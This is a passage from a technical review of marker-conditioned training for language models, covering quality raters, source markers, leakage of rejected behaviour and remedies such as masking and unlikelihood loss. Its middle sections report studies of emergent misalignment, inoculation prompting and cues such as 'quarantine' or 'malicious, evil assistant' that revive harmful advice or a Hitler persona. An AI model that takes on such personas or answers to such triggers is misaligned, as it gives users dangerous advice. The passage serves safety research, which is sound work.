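The rater can be much smaller than the model that uses its markers. *HelpSteer* (2023) uses a rater with 13 billion parameters to label the training data for a model with 70 billion. The rater learned to predict nine attributes by training on Open Assistant's ratings and a new set of human ratings.

SteerLM trains on a rater's scores for existing text, but its loss does not measure whether new text would receive the requested score. *HelpSteer2* (2024) addresses this with SteerLM 2.0, which applies the general formula given earlier and uses the rater's predictions to estimate p(m | x, y), the probability that a response carries the marker. The trained model generates several responses to a prompt, and further training moves its probabilities towards those the formula gives. This makes the model match the rater's judgments more closely, including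 any errors in them.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a less successful attempt to reproduce SteerLM. The trained model drifted far from its starting model, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, became very large. SteerLM trains a rater to predict the separate attributes, but the researchers used a fixed reward model and converted its scores into attributes by their own rules. The failure is little evidence about SteerLM itself, but it suggests that a marker with several attributes needs ratings of those attributes, and that splitting one overall score into several numbers is a poor substitute.

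### Model-written ratings and labels

Since 2023, language models have done much of the rating. *Introspective Training*, described in the previous section, used one to grade the quality of whole documents. A developer who does this does not need human verdicts to train a rater, but then has none to hold back for testing, and still needs to collect a sample to measure how often the rater is wrong.

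Automatic labels can be uneven in quality, as Castillo and colleagues found. To build a large vocabulary of markers, they used the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open language model. A sparse autoencoder had split that activity into 65,536 features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable property of a text. In practice, they report, some features respond to several unrelated things, some respond inconsistently, and many have no clear meaning. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged the features from short descriptions and the texts that activated them most. After this check and a filter for features that were too rare or too common, 16,261 remained, about a quarter of the total. They then merged similar features and selected 844 groups as markers for their larger model.

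The descriptions were unreliable guides to what the markers do. For each concept in a set, the team used labelled text to work out which combination of markers would steer the model towards it, then compared this with the combination they would have picked by matching descriptions to the concept. The similarity was 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. A correction learned from other concepts raised it to 0.41. As with CTRL's star ratings, a marker can have the wrong label even when its examples are consistent.

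These markers describe content and style, not human approval, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model's quality rating would disagree with a person's. A second language model ran the check that discarded most features. This check would remove labels that the second model judged incoherent, but not necessarily labels that both models interpreted differently from people.

### Marking by source

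A developer who knows where each response came from may not need a rater. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 responses come from a source where 90 percent are good, and 6,000 come from one where 40 percent are good. If the developer gives every response from the first source the positive marker and every response from the second the negative marker, the positive marker is 90 percent correct, almost as accurate as with the learned rater. The negative marker is only 60 percent correct, because 2,400 of the responses it covers are good. This method doesn't require rating each response, but the markers then also reflect every other difference between the sources, including the length, tone and usual subjects of their responses.

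*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used this approach on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, none of which had a human rating. GPT-4 had written the responses in about 6,000 of them, and GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had written the rest. Each speaker's turn began with the marker "GPT4" or "GPT3", and at generation the model always received the GPT-4 marker. Repeating the marker at every turn worked much better than giving it once at the start of the conversation.

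The training also gives more weight to the better source. With c for the source, the model maximises

Σ w(c) · log p(y | x, c),

where w is 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues derive this from a reinforcement-learning objective in which each source has a fixed reward r(c) and the model pays a penalty for moving away from the source's own distribution. The best solution to that problem is

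p*(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x, c) · exp(r(c)/β),

where β sets the size of the penalty. The last factor is the same for every response from one source, so it cancels, and the target under the GPT-4 marker is simply the way GPT-4 writes. With perfect training, the weights would make no difference. In a real model, both sources compete for the same parameters. The weights reduce the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations to the influence of 6,400, roughly equal to the 6,000 from GPT-4.

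Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model, in its version with 13 billion parameters. They tested it on three sets of questions, for which GPT-4 compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The figures are win rates in percent, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source markers and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
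| Source markers, equal weights | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights, no markers | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| Neither | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

The average of 77.3 was the highest among the models of this size that the researchers compared, ahead of 74.4 for Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had used far more human feedback. Removing the markers lowered the score by 16.8 points, and removing the weights lowered it by 3.3, which fits the argument that weights matter only because training is imperfect. When the researchers gave the finished model the GPT-3.5 marker, its performance fell sharply.

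The comparison with the GPT-4 conversations alone directly tests whether to mark weaker text or delete it. Keeping and marking it raised the average from 64.5 to 77.3. Most of that gain came from MT-bench, which includes follow-up questions, and Vicuna-bench showed almost none. The model evidently learned something from the weaker conversations that it could use under the GPT-4 marker. A neutral marker relies on the same kind of transfer.

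### Does the source stand for quality?

Wang and colleagues checked their assumption by drawing 128 conversations from each source and having GPT-4 score them from 1 to 10. The GPT-4 conversations scored higher overall and included more of the highest-quality ones. This supports the assumption about averages, but GPT-4 was judging its own conversations against the other source's, and language models may give higher scores to text in their own style. The same concern applies to the win rates, since GPT-4 also graded the new model, which had been trained to write like GPT-4.

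To address the second concern, Wang and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges. Their model still ranked first among the open models of its size. On exam questions with fixed answers, which need no judge, it scored 36.4 percent, compared with 35.0 for Llama 2 before fine-tuning. The other fine-tuned models in the comparison all scored lower than Llama 2. The model's advantage on the exam is much smaller than the win rates suggest, so a good part of what the marker conveys may be style.

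Even if GPT-4 is better on average, some of its responses are bad and many of GPT-3.5's are good. Wang and colleagues say their assumption may be "overly simplistic" and suggest rewards that reflect the quality of each conversation. Users may also have chosen GPT-4 for different questions. Having people compare both models' answers to the same prompts would be a better test.

A developer with a small rating budget can run that test before relying on the source. After rating 100 random responses from each of the two sources in the example above, the developer would have estimates of 90 and 40 percent with standard errors of about 3 and 5 points, which is easily precise enough to tell which source should get the positive marker. The same 200 ratings would be a very small training set for a learned rater. If only 65 and 55 percent of the two sources' responses turned out to be good, the marker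 would mainly teach the model to imitate one source's style, and the money would be better spent on rating individual responses.

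## How negatively marked examples can teach the behaviour they mark

A model trained with the ordinary loss learns to produce bad text when the negative marker is present. No term in the loss penalises bad text under the positive marker, so bad text becomes less likely there only because good text becomes more likely and the probabilities must add up to one.

The 400 rejected responses in the running example therefore train the model to write badly, and the developer relies on the marker to keep that behaviour out of normal use. Leakage occurs when the behaviour appears without the negative marker. The general formula given earlier describes ideal training, so it does not account for leakage.

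### Shared parameters

The same network processes every marker, so a change that makes bad text more likely under one marker can make it more likely under the others. A tiny model that chooses between a good and a bad answer to one prompt can illustrate this. The log-odds of the bad answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the good answer's) are a + b, where a is the same under every marker and b has a separate value for each. At first every b is zero and the bad answer has a 10 percent probability, or log-odds of −2.2.

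Suppose raters saw only the bad answer to this prompt and rejected it. The training data then contains that answer under the negative marker and nothing under the positive one. Since a and b count equally towards the log-odds, each training step raises both by the same amount. When the bad answer reaches 99 percent under the negative marker (a log-odds of 4.6), each has risen by 3.4. Under the positive marker the log-odds are now −2.2 + 3.4 = 1.2, so the model gives the bad answer 77 percent of the time, although no bad answer appeared with that marker in training.

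Approved answers to the same prompt would push *a* back down, so this kind of leakage should be worst on prompts where raters rejected every answer they read. The 77 percent figure does not predict the result for a large network, which has many more ways to separate the markers.

How unrated data is marked determines how many bad responses the model trains on under the negative marker. With the positive or neutral default, there are only the 400 rejected responses. With the learned rater in the earlier example, there are 3,460. The negative default puts all 4,000 bad responses under the negative marker, along with 5,400 good ones, and leaves 600 positive examples to counteract them. A small number under the negative marker is not reassuring, though, because the model then trains on the remaining bad responses under the positive or neutral marker.

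### Markers that carry little information

A model that ignores the marker learns bad text as ordinary text. Using the marker lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps predict the response. If every response is clearly good or clearly bad, the average saving is

H(quality) − H(quality | marker),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Correct markers on all 10,000 responses would save 0.67 per response. The actual treatments save less:

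| Unrated responses get | Loss saved per response | Responses with the negative marker | Bad responses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| the positive marker | 0.04 | 4% | 100% |
| the negative marker | 0.03 | 94% | 43% |
| the neutral marker | 0.07 | 4% | 100% |
| a learned rater's prediction | 0.29 | 43% | 81% |

Under the default rules, using the marker reduces the model's prediction error by a tiny amount compared with predicting a single word better, so training does little to encourage its use. The learned rater makes the marker much more useful, provided the rater's errors are random.

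The model can also associate the rejected behaviour with a feature of the rejected examples other than the marker. If raters read only programming answers that a filter flagged, nearly all the rejected responses will be about programming, and the model may learn to write badly about programming whatever the marker. Selective rating increases this risk under every default rule, because the negative examples, or at least their contrast with the positive ones, come from what people chose to rate.

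### Missing markers and markers the model writes

When a request has no marker, the model averages over the markers it learned, as an ordinary model averages over sources. In the running example, this average is 40 percent bad, however the developer treated the unrated responses. Forgetting the marker therefore raises the share of bad responses only a little with the positive default, and most with the negative and neutral ones, whose positive marker covers only good text. If every training example had a marker, the average is only a rough guide to what the model will write, as the tests with web addresses showed. If the developer instead left the 9,000 unrated responses unmarked, a model given no marker writes like those responses, including the bad ones.

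The model can also return to this average by itself if the loss covers the markers. Korbak and colleagues used such a loss, so their model learned to predict each sentence's marker as one more token. Suppose one sentence in 20 has the negative marker and the model reproduces that rate independently for each sentence. A text of 20 sentences then has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one negative marker, followed by the kind of text it stands for. Korbak and colleagues blocked the negative marker during generation. Without that block, the negative default is the most at risk, because 94 percent of its responses have the negative marker. A model trained with a neutral token would mostly write that token, followed by average text.

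### Contexts that outweigh the marker

The text before a response is also evidence of its quality, and it can point the other way. If context and marker are independent once the quality is known, their effects on the odds multiply:

odds of a bad response = odds in the data · context factor / marker factor.

The odds of a bad response in the data are 40 to 60, or 0.67. After a context that appears 20 times as often before bad responses as before good ones, the chance of a bad response is 93 percent without any marker. The learned rater's positive marker lowers the odds by a factor of 6.4, which leaves a 68 percent chance. With the positive default, the factor is only 1.11 and the chance is 92 percent. The negative and neutral defaults put no bad responses under the positive marker, so the formula gives a chance of zero. But the model has to extrapolate from 600 approved responses, few of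 which are likely to follow such a context.

The list of email addresses that defeated the positive marker in Korbak and colleagues' adversarial search, described earlier, probably worked this way. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in two other toxicity markers, a numerical score and a sentence saying whether a post was toxic. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, the markers lowered average toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 respectively, on a 100-point scale. On prompts that other researchers had designed to draw toxic text from GPT-2, they lowered it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

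### Triggers and new tokens

Most recent experiments on leakage concern emergent misalignment, which is more alarming than rudeness or bad style. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described how a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, so leaked behaviour can be worse than anything in the marked examples.

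A meaningless token can confine misaligned behaviour to prompts that include it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special string of characters in the user's prompt, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise. The string worked like a negative marker with no positive counterpart, and half of the data were examples of how to behave without it.

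A marker on bad examples protects the model only if other examples lack it. When Tan and colleagues put the same string before every example in a dataset that contained only insecure code, it gave no protection. A string that appears on every example carries no information within that dataset, so training does not push the model to link the bad behaviour to it.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing an actual marker in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and taught the model its meaning in an intermediate training stage, using about 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, AI systems misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, denoted by the new token, and behave normally outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing harmful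 financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation.

Without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model fine-tuned on the same prompts without the intermediate training. On six tests of broader misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. Good traits still carried over. When the harmful answers were also in German or Shakespearean prose, the model tended to keep that style outside quarantine mode. This matters for marker-conditioned training, which depends on useful knowledge transferring from one marker to another without bad behaviour transferring too.

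The boundary was weak, however. These are the misalignment rates when the system prompt named a mode in ordinary words, without the new token:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21% | 17% |
| sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| simulation | 43% | 33% |
| quarantine | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" brought harmful advice back to about the level of the model without the intermediate training. Before the harmful fine-tuning, none of these words had any effect.

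O'Brien and colleagues chose a new token partly because a developer can stop the model from writing it. But after they used reinforcement learning to reward harmful advice, their models sometimes described their own state with the word "quarantine", and English synonyms for the token often brought back the bad behaviour. Blocking one token therefore might not stop a model from writing its own cue. In another version of that training, the reward also depended on following precise formatting instructions, and the formatting requests became a partial cue for misalignment.

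The containment also depended on the set-up. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model, and in a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced broader misalignment but not harmful advice. Documents in which the quarantine mode only made an AI talk about baking also gave some protection, so the meaning of the token explains only part of the effect.

### Instructions that account for bad data

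A plain-language instruction can limit how far bad behaviour spreads, even when every training example shows that behaviour. In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction after training. Tan and colleagues placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, cheating on tests, and odd aesthetic preferences. Each dataset normally causes emergent misalignment, and the instruction nearly eliminated it. A control prompt worded like an effective one, but with no mention of faulty code, did not help.

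Another test used harmless behaviour and an arrangement of markers closer to the usual one. Half of the answers in a set of mathematics problems were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on these answers with no added instruction answered other questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish half reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent.

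Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad data less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The tiny model above gives a similar result. If the negative marker already raises the log-odds of the bad answer by 5 before training, that answer starts at 94 percent. Reaching 99 percent then raises the shared number a by 0.9 instead of 3.4, and the bad answer's probability under the positive marker ends at 21 percent instead of 77.

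By the same reasoning, instructions should work better if the model responds to them strongly before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found this pattern in experiments across four settings. They also report that the method left the learning of wanted skills largely intact. A developer could therefore choose a negative marker's wording by testing how strongly the model responds to it before training, but effective wording may be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out the bad behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused. Of ten rewordings, the best asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

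The instruction held back the broad misalignment, but the models still showed the narrow fault they had been trained on, such as writing insecure code, when the instruction was absent. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction described malice in general and not the specific fault. For preference markers, the narrow fault is the more worrying part of the result because it is the behaviour raters rejected.

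Unlike preference markers, these instructions rely on meanings the model has already learned, and the developer removes them at test time without replacing them with a positive marker. The experiments therefore resemble training on negatively marked and unmarked text, then generating without a marker.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues had noticed that various system prompts, including "You write secure code", could revive the suppressed behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it under other system prompts. Even a prompt describing the model as a truth-seeking AI produced misaligned answers, although it had no such effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code. The rate of misaligned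 answers varied by prompt and reached 31 percent.

A prompt that forbids a behaviour could also elicit it. In another experiment, the training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 whose answers matched Hitler's biography and shared a distinctive format. A model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of tests that used the same format. A model trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so when tested without the instruction. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates.

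The results varied a lot between training runs. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 percent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues excluded one of ten runs, in which inoculation had failed altogether. With a different training instruction, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the persona can return, but doesn't establish how often it typically does.

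*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers an explanation for the odd cues. It compared the model's internal activity under different prompts and found that those that revived more of the suppressed behaviour produced activity closer to that of the training instruction. Two sentences with opposite meanings can produce similar activity if they share words and form. This could be a problem for pairs such as "Advantage: positive" and "Advantage: negative", whose wording is nearly identical. Unlike the opposite prompts in these experiments, however, a positive marker has its own training examples, which should teach the model to distinguish the two markers.

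A model can also learn to associate the behaviour with features that nobody intended as markers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversations, without markers. Under standard tests, less than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3 percent when it was told in the system prompt to answer as a Python string. A model trained on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its replies to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In a preference dataset, the subject or format of the rejected responses could act as an unintended marker in the same way.

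Leakage was weaker when the bad text came from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set with the same instruction. With that instruction in the test prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own text and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own text gave none under harmless or opposite prompts. Training on its own text also reduced leakage in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. If this pattern extends to preference markers, rejected responses from the model's own logs would be safer negative examples than bad text from other sources.

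Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such differences help explain better results at Anthropic, where researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in reinforcement learning. In that setting, the model trains on its own output and reasons before it answers. The reasoning may also help. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the restored instruction was 18.4 percent after ordinary training on another model's answers, and 3.1 percent when the training text included that model's reasoning. When the team removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers, misalignment was 6.3 percent, so the reasoning itself accounts for a small part of the difference.

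The markers that best contain a behaviour may also be the strongest triggers for it. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment in normal use also triggered it most strongly when restored to the prompt. The correlation was almost perfect. If the same holds for preference markers, making the negative marker more distinct would improve behaviour when the marker is absent but worsen it whenever something similar appears in a prompt.

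### Text labelled false

A model may also learn the content of a text despite its label. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues (2026) on "negation neglect", the finding that models struggle to learn negated and conditional statements from pretraining-style text. The difficulty extends to safety-relevant behaviour. A document that describes a claim and calls it false may therefore still teach the claim.

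In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, each document showed an AI behaving badly and said that this happened only in quarantine mode. Adding more documents at first reduced the rate of harmful advice, which reached its low for this series of tests, 26 percent, at 300 million tokens. At 1.8 billion tokens it was back up to 38 percent. The team suspects that the examples of bad behaviour may have become more prominent than the condition attached to them, but did not test this explanation.

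*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) studied the related case of models trained to assert falsehoods, comparing how strongly they internally represented the true and false versions of each fact. Misalignment was greatest in models that still represented the truth while asserting the falsehood, and least in those where the false version had replaced the true one. These models learned to state falsehoods as their own answers, so the study doesn't measure whether a "false" label stops a model from believing what it reads. But it points to a risk in training on negatively marked falsehoods, because a model that learns to write them under the marker while still representing the truth matches the condition associated with the most misalignment.

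Preference markers are difficult to use because the developer wants the model to carry over some content from negatively marked answers when it is given the positive marker. A rude answer with correct facts is useful only if the model can give those facts under the positive marker. But a polite answer with wrong facts has the same negative marker, and the loss doesn't show which parts of either answer people rejected.

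### The case for keeping bad examples

The main argument for accepting these risks is that a model must be able to represent a behaviour to avoid it. A model that was never trained on insults may not detect one in its own output. Korbak and colleagues add that filtering makes the data less diverse, which can leave a model less robust and strengthen its social biases.

Evidence from filtering gives this argument modest support. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on the Pile with and without its most toxic text. Removing about 9 percent of the data lowered scores on recognising toxic text by an average of 1 percent and lowered measures of generating it by 18 percent.

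Li and colleagues tested the argument more directly by training models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data, and none had markers. The team then tried to reduce toxicity by steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, where a rise indicates damage to general ability.

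| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | Toxicity on provoking prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the added posts made the model more toxic, as expected with the ordinary loss. But weak steering of the model trained on the mixed data gave lower toxicity than medium steering of the model trained on clean data, and did less damage to general ability. It also outperformed both kinds of toxicity marker on both sets of prompts, with a lower loss.

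The internal measurements fit the explanation. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately after training with 25 percent 4chan posts than after training with none. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, also benefited, as steering did. It left toxicity on ToxiGen at 38.9 after clean pretraining and 27.5 after pretraining with 10 percent 4chan posts. The same added posts improved the result of ordinary fine-tuning by less than two points.

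With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the data and rose again at higher shares. The mixed data helped against an automated search for harmful prompts only when combined with strong steering. Attacks then succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the mixed-data model and 46 percent against the clean model. Without steering, the rates were 82 and 80 percent.

These results support keeping some bad text in pretraining when the developer will suppress the behaviour later. They are weaker evidence for negative markers, because the 4chan posts had none, and Li and colleagues give only one result for each kind of marker, not a comparison with and without the posts. The argument also applies less to fine-tuning. Web text contains a lot of rude and careless writing, so a model pretrained on it probably doesn't need 400 rejected responses to learn what such writing looks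 like, though those responses can still teach it which faults these raters object to.

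## Changing what the model learns from negatively marked examples

With the ordinary loss, training raises the probability of every rejected response under the negative marker, and leakage follows from that increase. Inoculation prompting keeps the loss and changes the prompt. A developer can instead change the part of the loss that comes from rejected text. If f(p) is the loss on a rejected token to which the model gives probability p, the total is

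loss = − Σ log p (over all other response tokens) + Σ f(p) (over rejected tokens),

and the main choices of f are:

- ordinary marker-conditioned training: f(p) = − log p
- loss masking: f(p) = 0, with the rejected text still in the input
- unlikelihood loss: f(p) = − α · log(1 − p), where α sets the strength

Removal also makes the second sum zero, but it takes the text out of the input as well.

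In the previous section's tiny model, raters had seen only a bad answer to a prompt, and ordinary training raised that answer's probability under the positive marker from 10 to 77 percent. Removing the bad answer from the training data or masking its loss would leave the probability at 10 percent. An unlikelihood loss would lower it further if the developer computes the loss with the positive marker in the prompt. Penalising bad text under the negative marker is of little use because it mainly changes what the model writes under that marker.

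All these remedies apply only to text with the negative marker. Under the positive or neutral default, 3,600 bad responses have a different marker, so the remedies don't affect them.

### Removing rejected text

Deleting the 400 rejected responses rules out any leakage from them, but it removes whatever useful knowledge they contained. The model also never learns what the negative marker means, so guidance cannot contrast it with the positive marker. Earlier results differ on how much the deleted text matters. OpenChat did better by keeping and marking its weaker conversations, while filtering performed almost as well as markers on some of Korbak and colleagues' tasks.

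Removing negatively marked examples also removes good responses that were marked negative by mistake. With the learned rater, the developer would delete 4,270 responses, 810 of them good. With the negative default, the developer would delete 9,400 responses, 5,400 of them good, and train on only the 600 approved responses.

A developer can also remove parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that know little medicine but still know biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. A classifier labelled each token of a web corpus as medical or not. They compared deleting medical documents, masking the loss on medical tokens, and replacing those tokens with a placeholder whose loss was also masked.

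Filtering tokens harmed the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same reduction in medical ability. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford measured how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. It would need less than 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute if tokens had been replaced, and about 1/30 if documents had been deleted. A likely reason is that many medical sentences appear in documents about something else, so deleting documents either misses them or removes a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

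These results depend on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the filter's threshold to remove more text, including harmless text. Large enough models still learned most other subjects from what remained, though aggressive filtering reduced performance everywhere. A developer with only 10,000 responses could not discard as much good text.

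Medicine is also easier to remove than bad quality, because medical text contains words and facts that rarely appear elsewhere, while a rude or careless answer consists mostly of ordinary words. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, and the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one. They suggest that the placeholder model only had to distinguish tokens it had trained on from tokens it had not. They do not expect this to work for toxicity, because the words in toxic text also appear in other contexts.

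### Reading bad text without learning to write it

If a training example consists of a prompt and one rejected response, masking the response leaves no loss, because no loss is computed on the prompt either. The model learns nothing from the example, so masking has the same effect as removing the example but uses more compute.

Masking bad text teaches the model something only if the model must still predict text that follows it. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user points out the mistake, and the chatbot corrects it. The developer can mask the wrong answer and train on the correction. A model can predict the correction more easily if it has represented what was wrong, so training improves its representation of the wrong answer without making that answer more likely. In pretraining, the rest of the document provides this signal.

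Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested the idea on toxic text and called it SLUNG. They took OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text from its data, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining. They replaced about 5 percent of those tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier then scored every sentence. Of the 212 million Reddit tokens, 97 million were in harmless sentences, 81 million in possibly toxic ones and 34 million in definitely toxic ones. The masked version excluded the possibly and definitely toxic sentences from the loss.

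The team measured understanding by training a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity. They measured generation by scoring the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text improved recognition but produced the most toxic output of any version. The masked model recognised toxic text even better and wrote significantly less of it. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the benefit came from the toxic text. The advantage remained after the team fine-tuned the models to follow instructions.

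In shorter runs with up to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked model's output still became somewhat more toxic as the number of those tokens grew, though much less than with ordinary training. Rathi and Radford also warn that a model may form useful representations of masked text because the text is still part of its input. Their relearning test supports this. When they fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text, the one trained with loss masking caught up with an unfiltered model using about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained with placeholders.

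If a good response is given the negative marker, masking mostly wastes it, because the model never learns to write it, though the response can still help the model predict what follows. This does fairly little harm if there is plenty of other text. Wang and colleagues masked every possibly toxic sentence, which presumably included many harmless ones, and their model still predicted unseen harmless Reddit text just as well as the version trained only on harmless sentences.

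### Masking only the rejected words

Masking part of a response makes a later message unnecessary. If raters rejected an answer because of one insult, the developer can mask the insult and train the model on the facts around it.

A second SLUNG experiment shows that a model can learn from the rest of a text in this way. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short passages about invented authors, treating the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. They then asked the model questions about these authors and used GPT-4o to grade the answers.

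| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The original model often copied names from the questions. The masked model rarely did, and instead wrote "she is best known for" or left the subject out. Masking doesn't penalise names, so this wasn't guaranteed. It may be because the model still trained on sentences that used pronouns, which became more likely by comparison. Masking also reduced the number of fully correct answers by about a quarter.

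Raters usually judge a whole response, so the developer also needs a way to find the words the raters objected to. *TLCR* (2024) gives GPT-4 a rejected response together with the preferred one and asks it to improve the rejected response with as few changes as possible. Words that GPT-4 deletes or replaces count as negative, words it adds as positive, and unchanged words as neutral. *TLCR* uses these labels to train a model that rewards individual tokens in reinforcement learning, but a developer could use them to decide which tokens to mask. The method works less well when an answer is wrong throughout, because a small edit can't fix it.

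The labels may not need to be so detailed. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of the text that contained it. Filtering with these classifiers was only slightly less effective. It probably helped that medical vocabulary is easy to recognize, and words that make an answer unhelpful are likely to be harder to pick out.

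### Unlikelihood loss

An unlikelihood loss lowers the probability that the model gives to rejected text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. When their ordinary model always chose the most likely next word, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. They added the penalty −α · log(1 − p) for words that had already appeared in the context, where p is the probability the model gives the word and α is the penalty's weight. This reduced the repetition without making the model worse at predicting text.

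The same penalty can damage fluency when a developer applies it to whole rejected responses. One training step lowers a token's score, the number from which the model computes its probability, in proportion to α · p. It lowers the score of a token with a probability of 0.9 by 900 times as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.001. In a rejected response, the high-probability tokens are mostly articles, punctuation and the ends of common phrases, which are just as common in good responses. The score of an unusual insult hardly changes. The probability taken from a penalised token goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, so the loss doesn't teach the model what to write instead.

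Suppose all 10,000 responses in the running example begin with "The", and the developer has correctly marked the 6,000 good and 4,000 bad ones. With α = 1 and no markers in the input, the part of the loss that concerns the first word is

− 6,000 · log p − 4,000 · log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The model would begin 40 percent of its responses with words that no example in the data begins with. With α = 0.1, p would be 0.94, but the penalty on truly bad words would also be ten times weaker.

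Welleck and colleagues avoided this conflict by never penalising the word that came next in the training text. Fluency therefore depends largely on how precisely developers can choose the penalised words. Wang and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss only to the 34 million definitely toxic tokens, because extending it to the possibly toxic sentences made the model slightly worse. Even so, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was worse with the unlikelihood loss (17.91) than with masking (17.14). The damage was confined to text that resembled the penalised examples, and on the general web text of the original corpus the two methods were almost equal (10.83 and 10.82).

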